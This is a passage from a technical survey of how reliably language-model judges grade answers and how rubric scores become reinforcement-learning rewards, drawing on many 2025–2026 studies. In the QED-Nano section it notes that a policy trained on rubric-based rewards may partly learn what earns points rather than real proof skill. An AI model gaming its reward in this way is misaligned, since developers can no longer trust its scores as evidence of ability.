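The experiment also shows how the ICC can be misleading. On six other questions whose examiners had published no rubric, most of them writing tasks, the ICC was only 0.47. The judges disagreed about as much as they did on the questions with detailed rubrics, but they gave all six sets of answers similar marks, so their disagreement was large relative to the differences between the sets. The same thing happened with the similar answers in the earlier table. Lin can't tell whether the writing was equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish better from worse.

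No human graders took part, so the experiment measures the judges' consistency, not their correctness. If every judge gave full marks to the same false argument, the ICC would count those marks as a real difference between answers. The result still supports using a cheaper judge when there is an official answer to compare with.

### Zhu's warning about internal consistency

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some reliability statistics can provide very little information about the judge. These statistics are tempting because they need only one judge and one round of grading.

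Zhu assembled 210 answers to 15 science questions from prepared sentences. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so Zhu knew the correct verdict on every element without human labels. In place of a missing element, the answer often had a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable.

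A common measure of internal consistency is KR-20, which rises when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

*K* is the number of criteria, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. In the correct labels, about 55 per cent of the answers met each criterion, and the total scores had a variance of 4.67. The formula gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

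KR-20 was 0.5231 for the correct labels and 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, so a grader that never made a mistake would also have scored 0.52. The value mostly reflected the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 per cent, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied.

The near-perfect match was partly a coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge tended to make several errors in the same answer, which raised KR-20 again. Clustered mistakes can therefore make a judge look more reliable.

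The comparison with correct labels was much more useful. It showed that the judge was too lenient, accepting 10.4 per cent of the elements that were absent and rejecting only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so the rubric's author can start by rewriting those five.

Zhu found the same problem with two statistics for pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of five elements, they gave:

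| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that match the correct labels | 0.928 | 1 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |

Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often the pass/fail decision would match the one based on the whole set. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Neither is meant to measure how often the judge is right, and both were lower for the perfect labels than for the judge.

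The 0.928 figure excludes the 30 answers for which the judge's output was unusable. If each of those counts as a wrong decision, the figure falls to 0.795.

### Choosing a statistic

Zhu's advice is to start from the question and not from the data that happen to be available. Extended to the other checks, that gives:

| Question | Statistic | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge wrongly accept or reject? | Two error rates, for each criterion | Gold labels |
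| How far are its scores from the right ones? | Average error, with weighted kappa | Gold labels |
| Would another judge give the same score? | ICC | Several judges |
| Would this judge give the same score again? | Share of verdicts that stay the same | Repeated grading |
| Does the wording of the instructions matter? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings |
| Do the criteria rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | One round of grading |
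| Would a pass survive a different set of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis accuracy | One round of grading |

The two error rates are useful for another reason, which is that an evaluator can use them to correct a benchmark score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people 88.3 per cent of the time, but its errors ran in the opposite direction to those of Zhu's judge. It rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3 per cent of the others. If the same judge passed 70 per cent of a new set of answers, the estimated true share would be

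$$\frac{0.70-0.03}{0.85-0.03}=0.82$$

The corrected accuracy is the judge's overall acceptance rate minus its acceptance rate for incorrect answers, divided by the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited numbers of human labels and test answers. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the human-labeled ones, which may not hold if a different model wrote the new answers.

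### Agent tasks and olympiad proofs

Exam answers are short, and Zhu's answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on much longer material. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, each on whether a piece of work meets one criterion. The work is either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's actions, averaging 49,400.

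Two groups of people labelled every case and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The percentage is nearly the same as in the example with a kappa of 0.44, but kappa is higher here mainly because the two verdicts were about equally common.

Peng and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on research reports, with 94.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4 was best on coding records, with 89.4 per cent. Individual annotators' labels, scored against the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5 per cent on reports and 90.5 per cent on coding records, so the best judges were about as accurate as a trained annotator. But the researchers had removed about 6 per cent of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so judges would probably do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

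The judges' two main mistakes were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and demanding something that the criterion didn't require. Asking a judge to check four or five criteria at once also lowered its accuracy on coding records, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Proofs are even harder to grade reliably. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a misapplied theorem or a gap in the logic, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. This produced 48 solutions with scores from 0 to 7. Two experts graded them with a weighted kappa of 0.76, and their scores were within a point of each other for 85 per cent of the solutions.

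No judge reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best reached 0.53. Most judges graded too generously when they had the marking scheme, and some smaller ones did better without it because they couldn't follow the reference solution. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so current judges may come closer to the experts.

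Taking the most common of 16 grades for the proofs raised weighted kappa by only about 5 per cent of its value. On RuVerBench, most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Repeated votes from one judge aren't independent, and neither are repeated runs of a respondent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the correlation between a judge's errors across repeated votes was at least 0.94 for models from the Qwen3 family. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

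Votes from different judges may be more useful than repeated votes from one judge. On RuVerBench, three of the strongest judges shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding records. But Yang and colleagues warn that mixing model families doesn't make the errors independent, and their mixed panels gained less than independent voters would have.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

A judge should base its verdicts on the answers, but they may be partly predictable from the rubric alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-7B grade four models' answers to health questions. They then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 80 to 88 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

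This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier that learned to recognise the hard ones would predict many failures correctly. The researchers therefore ran two further tests in which the right verdict should change:

| What they changed | Verdict changed as it should |
|---|---|
| An answer that meets the criterion replaced by one that doesn't | 37.7% |
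| The criterion reversed, for answers by Gemma | 16.8% |
| The criterion reversed, for answers by Llama | 32.2% |

These are much stronger evidence of a fault. However, the judge was a small model from an old generation, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, which the researchers checked by hand. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current judges, but the test is easy to repeat on them. In the coat rubric, an evaluator could change "the second cut applies to £192" to "the second cut applies to £240" and see whether the verdicts reverse.

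Smaller changes to the instructions or rubric can also affect grading. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence for each criterion, accuracy on coding records rose by 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) measured how much scores changed when a rubric was reordered or paraphrased. Scores changed more when the grading method relied directly on the rubric's text than when it first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

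Testing two or three wordings isn't enough to measure how much a judge's scores depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhu simulated a judge that always gave an answer the same score under the same wording, but shifted its scores when the wording changed. The share of score variance that came from the answers averaged 0.87, but in simulated studies with three wordings each, nine in ten estimates fell between 0.67 and 0.99. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses six equivalent sets of instructions for every criterion.

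### Why the results differ

Lin's judges reached 0.92 when compared with each other, while the olympiad judges in Ospanov and colleagues' study stayed below 0.70 when compared with experts. The difference doesn't show that exams are easier to grade, because models can agree closely on a score that an expert would reject.

The tasks differ in how much of the grading the reference material decides. An official answer to an exam question often decides the mark, so the judge only has to compare two texts. A reference proof leaves more to the judge, who must still follow the respondent's argument and decide how serious each error is. This may also explain why criteria were redundant in Lin's experiment but brought judges' grades closer to the experts' in Ma and colleagues' work on proofs, where partial credit depends on decisions that the official solution doesn't contain.

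Length also matters, because a judge of a coding agent may need to find one forbidden action among hundreds of permitted ones. The researchers also designed the errors in the olympiad solutions to be subtle, which errors in ordinary wrong answers often aren't.

Agreement between human annotators limits what comparing a judge with them can show. On one benchmark in Yang and colleagues' study, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the annotators, who reached 0.92 with each other, so the judge had clear room to improve. On another, the judge's kappa of 0.62 was already above the annotators' 0.56, so a higher value might only mean that the judge had learned their habits.

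### What to report

An evaluator should measure reliability on the actual task, and repeat the checks whenever the judge, its instructions or the rubric changes. This template uses invented results for a set of discount problems, each graded with the three-point rubric:

| Item | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Answers | 200 answers to 40 problems, with three criteria each. Correct scores averaged 2.1 out of 3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. |
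| Gold labels | Two teachers graded every answer independently. They agreed on 95% of criteria (kappa 0.88) and settled the rest together. |
| Judge | Model and version, full instructions, temperature, and one criterion per call. |
| Errors | The judge accepted 18 of 180 unmet criteria (10%) and rejected 21 of 420 met ones (5%). Twelve of the wrong acceptances were on the second criterion. |
| Agreement | 93.5% of verdicts matched the gold labels (kappa 0.85). |
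| Uncertainty | 95% interval for wrong acceptances: 5% to 16%, from resampling whole problems. |
| Known scores | All 20 blank answers got 0. Of 40 official solutions, 39 got 3 and one got 2. |
| Repeats | The judge gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of criteria. |
| Wording | Across six versions of the instructions, the average score ranged from 2.05 to 2.16. |
| Unusable outputs | Three, all usable after one rerun. |
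| Corrected result | On the full benchmark, the judge marked 74% of criteria as met. After correction for its error rates, the estimate is 75%. |

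## Finding graders that are too strict, too lenient or unstable

A grader can rank answers well and still give the wrong scores. The simplest fault is severity, a tendency to score lower than other graders. Another is halo, where one impression affects the score on every criterion, so that a fluent proof earns points for steps it doesn't contain. Psychologists described halo in human raters as early as 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately to avoid it. Some graders also overuse the middle scores, which makes weak answers score too high and strong ones too low.

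Human graders can become stricter or more lenient over time. An AI judge can change suddenly when its developer updates the model, so the same answers can get different scores.

### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, adds the grader to the Rasch models for ordered scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in this form:

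$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta-\delta-\lambda-\tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the item's difficulty, λ (lambda) is the grader's severity and τₖ is the threshold for score *k*. Raising the grader's severity by one unit has the same effect on scores as raising the item's difficulty by one unit.

Suppose two judges each grade one answer to the coat problem, which has a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5. A strict judge gives answer A 1 point, and a lenient judge gives answer B 2 points. The evaluator already knows both judges' severities from other work. To estimate each answer's quality, the evaluator finds the value of θ at which the expected score equals the actual one:

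| Answer | Score | Quality if severity is ignored | Judge's severity | Corrected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.61 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 | −1 | −0.12 |

Answer A now ranks higher. A judge with a severity of 0 would give A 1.69 points on average and B 1.33. But each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 because it comes from a single score, so a real comparison would need many more scores.

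The judges must also have graded some of the same answers, or be linked through other judges. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell a strict judge from one who received worse answers. If every judge grades every answer, severity affects all the answers equally and hardly changes their ranking, though it still matters when there is a pass mark.

### Twelve judges grade the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays that two trained people had scored.

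On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so an evaluator who looked only at correlation would miss the 219-point gap between the two models. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from essay-marking websites that didn't identify the graders, but this doesn't affect the gap between the models.

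On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1 per cent. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two raters, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the raters'. But in *Judging the Judges*, another analysis of writing scores, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

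The judges also seemed to avoid extreme scores. They gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than the human graders, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human grader overrated. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The pattern remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

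Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between scores on different criteria after removing what the Rasch model predicted. A planned comparison across different tests suggested that judges had more halo than trained people. But when judges and people scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than people.

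Grading each criterion in a separate call reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. Separate calls don't guarantee that an overall verdict follows the rubric, so *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much of that verdict the rubric explains.

### When one severity value is not enough

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with people who rated social media comments for hate speech. The models and the people answered the same ten questions, which range from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. On 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine models gave "more hateful" answers more readily than the median person. In the Rasch model, this is low severity, because higher scores mean more hateful.

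The models' severity varied by question, so a single value for each model didn't fully describe it. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The language models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but generally less ready to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Correcting every question by the same amount would therefore correct the hate speech question too little and the genocide question too much.

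Reversing the order of the questions also made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to choose more hateful answers. Their odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one fell by about 24 to 46 per cent.

The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, even though the models agreed well with each other about violence. The disorder is a good reason to check whether the models can use all five answers. These questions had already been reduced to two answers for people in the original dataset.

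Even after correction for severity, LLM judges and human raters may find different answers hard to rate. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, and compared their ratings with those of eight human raters. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's ratings separately. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the gaps between the actual and predicted ratings, and called the result residual hardness.

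The two groups' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness values had a correlation of only 0.09. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the correlations were 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation for hardness, because each hardness value comes from only a few ratings.

The differences between criteria are more informative. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters:

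| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Checking claims against the article seems to have been especially hard for these judges, which had at most 14 billion parameters. Stronger judges may do better. An evaluator could send people the cases that are easy for people but hard for judges, but these are difficult to identify in advance. A classifier for identifying them, based on features such as length and the number of digits, scored 0.63 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

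### How many graders or items to add

Generalizability theory splits the variance in scores by source and predicts how much more reliable the scores would be with more graders or items. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which US students take for college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every text from 0 to 6.

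The models' scores had these variances:

| Source | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Task | 0.037 | 0 |
| Grader | 0.036 | 0 |
| Student and task | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student and grader | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Task and grader | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| All three, plus unexplained variation | 0.311 | 0.396 |

The "student and task" variance is large when different students do well on different tasks, and the "student and grader" variance is large when graders rank the students differently.

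If all the students do the same tasks and have the same graders, a harder task or a stricter grader doesn't change their ranking. Only the sources that involve students count as error, and the reliability of the ranking is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{st}}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{sg}}{n_g}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{stg}}{n_t n_g}}$$

The letters *s*, *t* and *g* stand for student, task and grader, and each *n* is the number of tasks or graders. For one story and one model, *G* is 0.345/(0.345 + 0.130 + 0.094 + 0.311), or 0.39. The same calculation gives the other values:

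| Tasks | Graders | Models, stories | Models, emails | People, stories | People, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Adding emails helps much more than adding graders. An unlimited number of models grading one email would reach only 0.44, the same as one model grading two emails. On an AI benchmark, the equivalent choice is often between adding judges and adding items.

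Mixing people and models also helped. One person and two models ranked students more reliably than three models did. But for emails, one person and one model did better than one person and two models, because a simple average of three scores gives the models two-thirds of the weight.

These language models are old, and two people are too few to show how much human graders vary. The models also differed much less in severity than Sunkavalli's judges, possibly because Song and colleagues gave the models sample answers at several score levels.

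When scores have to meet a pass mark, differences in severity between judges also count as error. In Sunkavalli's audit, error accounted for 39.8 per cent of the total variance when one judge graded once. Averaging three gradings by the same judge would lower this to 34.6 per cent, while averaging one grading from each of three judges would lower it to 13.3 per cent. Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that the judges share, and 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the human graders.

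### One judge under several prompts

Scores also vary with the wording of the judge's prompt. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues tested seven judges with an original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They fitted a graded response model to the scores and set two requirements.

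The first concerns how much the estimated quality of the work varies among pieces that got the same score. This variance should be similar for every version of the prompt, with a standard deviation of no more than 10 per cent of its mean. The other requirement is a reliability of at least 0.7, where

$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates}+\text{average error variance}}$$

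No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for news summaries. On generated images, every judge had a reliability of at least 0.80, but none met the requirement for consistency between prompts. More detailed instructions generally made judges of dialogue less sensitive to wording. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised their reliability, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

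Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure, like KR-20, depends on how much the samples differ in quality. Suppose a judge's error variance is 0.25. If the quality estimates have a variance of 1, its reliability is 0.80 and it passes. If the samples are more similar and that variance is 0.4, its reliability is 0.62 and it fails, although it is just as precise. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an analysis of 889 datasets, likewise treats reliability as a property of each use of a test rather than the test itself.

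One of Choi and colleagues' own results fits this objection. When the judges had to say whether replies in a conversation were understandable, all seven had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. These values may be low because the replies were too similar or the yes/no scale was too coarse, rather than because all seven models were incapable of judging. An evaluator should therefore report the error variance and the spread of the samples alongside the reliability, and compare judges only on the same samples.

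### When to correct the scores and when to replace the judge

Statistical correction can work when a judge ranks answers well but uses the scale differently from people. For the news summaries in Choi and colleagues' study, the judges' estimates of coherence rose steadily with human scores, so rescaling could bring the two closer. On one image-editing task, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. Rescaling can't fix that, because the judges may be measuring something else.

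Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average difference from the human scores reduced it to 167 points when that average was estimated from 10 human-graded essays, and to 160 when it was estimated from 100. Fitting a straight line to the 100 essays reduced it to 154, but a more flexible method overfitted and reduced it only to 178.

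Correction was less successful for individual pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. The human scores contain errors too, but a combined error rate of 26 per cent is too high for unsupervised decisions.

Human graders' scores may also need correcting. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of AI outputs from the graders' severity and overuse of middle scores.

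The choice of remedy depends on the fault:

| What the evaluator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A judge is too strict or lenient by a constant amount | Subtract the average difference |
| The difference changes steadily with quality | Fit a line to human-graded answers |
| Severity varies between criteria | Correct each criterion separately |
| One impression affects all the criteria | Grade each criterion in a separate call, then test again |
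| Trained people disagree about what a criterion means | Rewrite the criterion |
| Graders can't tell neighbouring levels apart | Clarify or merge the levels |
| A judge's scores don't rise with the human scores | Replace the judge |
| Corrected scores still lead to too many wrong decisions | Replace the judge or have people decide |

A correction may not carry over to a new rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the judges' severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

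Model updates also require a new correction. All five changes of version that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores of the Brazilian essays:

| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

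An evaluator who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without a new correction would see scores fall sharply even if the essays were no worse. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the four larger changes, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. It is best to grade a fixed set of essays in advance and save the scores, because the old version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

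## Turning graded scores into training rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer training on rubric scores has to choose an aggregation rule, which combines the judgments on separate criteria into one reward.

### Combining the criteria

The usual choice is a weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

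Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. With equal weights, the coat response with the subtraction error earns 0.67 and the lucky response earns 0.33. If the final price has a weight of 3 and the other two criteria have a weight of 1 each, the response with the subtraction error earns 0.4 and the lucky response earns 0.6. With these weights, training on the four coat responses would encourage the false rule and discourage the subtraction error.

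The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, from 1 to 10 in this study. The developer no longer has to set numerical weights, but it is harder to see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The overall score gave the best results. It raised scores by a relative 31 per cent at most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by a relative 7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

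A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the gain came from:

| What the judge used for its overall score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the best rubric's improvement. The weights seem to have mattered little, since the score was 38.8 per cent without labels for each criterion's importance and 37.2 per cent with them. GPT-4o mini also scored the trained models on HealthBench, so some of the gains there may reflect its preferences. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence because those questions have fixed answers.

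### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO, the training method in the coat example, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The strength of this effect is called the answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a strict judge takes a point off every answer, the average falls by a point too and the advantages stay the same. Dividing a weighted sum by the total weight has no effect in GRPO for a similar reason.

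Suppose the policy writes four proofs and none is complete. Right/wrong marks are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Scores out of 7 can provide a signal:

| Scores | GRPO advantages | Leave-one-out advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 5 | −1.26, −0.14, −0.14, 1.54 | −3.00, −0.33, −0.33, 3.67 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 1.00 |

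The last row shows the risk when GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation. If all four proofs deserved 3 points and the judge mistakenly gave one of them 4, all the advantages should be zero, but the overscored proof gets a larger advantage than the 5-point proof in the row above.

The leave-one-out method subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A one-point grading error then has much less influence than a real gap of several points, but it still produces an update.

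An answer's advantage also depends on which other answers happen to be in its group. A 2-point proof has a negative advantage when grouped with scores of 0, 2 and 5, but a positive one when grouped with 0, 0 and 2. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) compared the signs of advantages in small groups with the signs the same answers would have if the group contained 128 answers to the prompt. The signs differed most often in groups of two and four. Deliberately reversing some signs lowered a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, and reversing more lowered it further.

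Kim's remedy subtracts the median score instead of the average and divides by the median distance from that median. It generates one extra answer so that the group has a clear middle score. Accuracy rose from 78.9 to 83.5 per cent with two answers per update, but only from 84.5 to 84.6 per cent with eight.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem of a single misgraded proof. With scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the median distance from the median score is zero, so the published formula divides by a number close to zero and gives the last proof a huge advantage. A developer who uses this method with graded scores should set a minimum for the divisor.

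### How far apart the points should be

The points of a rubric, like those on the olympiad scale, often do not mark equal steps of progress, but training treats them as if they did. The spacing between points can determine whether training encourages partial work.

Take a group with one incorrect proof, two partial ones and one that is almost correct. These three sets of values keep the same order but give different advantages:

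| Values for incorrect, partial and almost correct | Incorrect | Each partial | Almost correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0, 1, 6 | −0.85 | −0.43 | 1.71 |
| 0, 4, 5 | −1.69 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The partial proofs have no effect under the top row's values. The middle row's values make them less likely, and the bottom row's make them more likely. The middle row uses the points from IMO-ProofBench, which were chosen for evaluation.

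The partial credit model (PCM) can help a developer space the rewards by identifying points that represent much more or much less progress than others. In the coat problem, expected scores of 1 and 2 correspond to abilities of −0.61 and 0.88, so the second point represents about 1.5 units of ability.

But the thresholds can't be used to set the rewards. The PCM gives no finite ability for a score of zero or full marks, so it can't be used to measure how far either is from the scores in between. Some thresholds may also be out of order, which would make the gap between them negative. And the estimates describe the models used in the fit, whereas the policy changes throughout training.

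Even perfect thresholds would only show how hard a score is to reach, not how much it is worth. Suppose a policy can write a safe partial proof that earns 3 points, or try a risky approach that earns 7 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky approach averages 3.5 points, so maximising the average reward favours it. If the partial proof earned 4 points, maximising the average would favour the partial proof instead. A developer who needs complete proofs should therefore prefer to give the partial proof 3 points, while one who wants useful partial results might prefer 4.

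### A graded reward for proofs

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used proof scores from 0 to 7 to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems, following Ma and colleagues' method. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats.

The judge had to be fast as well as accurate, because it graded 16 proofs for every problem in a batch. The team chose GPT-OSS-20B after finding it nearly as good as a version six times larger. They also left out problems that were very easy for the starting model or that it never solved, since the 16 proofs for such a problem tend to get similar scores.

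| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating a larger model's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Most of the progress on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points, but the benchmark uses the same kind of rubric as the reward, so the policy may partly have learned what earns points under such rubrics. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is more convincing because that benchmark checks only final answers, and the team did not train separately on those. No run used a right/wrong reward, so the experiments don't show how much partial credit contributed.

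### Caps and withheld scores

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) mixes the two kinds of reward. It has 12 tasks about how a given chess position could have arisen. Seven ask for a legal game that reaches the position in an exact number of moves. A program replays the game and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and a game that takes even slightly too long gets 0. A judge gave one such game 27.5 per cent for useful reasoning, but that score is only for diagnosis and doesn't affect the reward.

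The other five tasks ask for the last moves and a proof that no others are possible. A judge gives none, half or all of the credit for each of up to ten weighted steps. An answer with wrong moves, an incomplete proof or a fatal error scores at most 0.90. In two attempts at one of these tasks, GPT 6 Astra found the right moves but left gaps in the proof, earning 0.88 and 0.90.

With a cap that high, GRPO would barely distinguish incomplete proofs from complete ones. In a group with rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, the two proofs with rewards of 0.9 each have an advantage of 0.49, and the complete one has 0.74. With a cap of 0.5, the rewards would be 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which would give the same two proofs an advantage of 0 and the complete one 1.41. The lower cap seems better for a policy that can already write some complete proofs. But if no proof in a group is complete, the lower cap could erase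 differences between the best ones.

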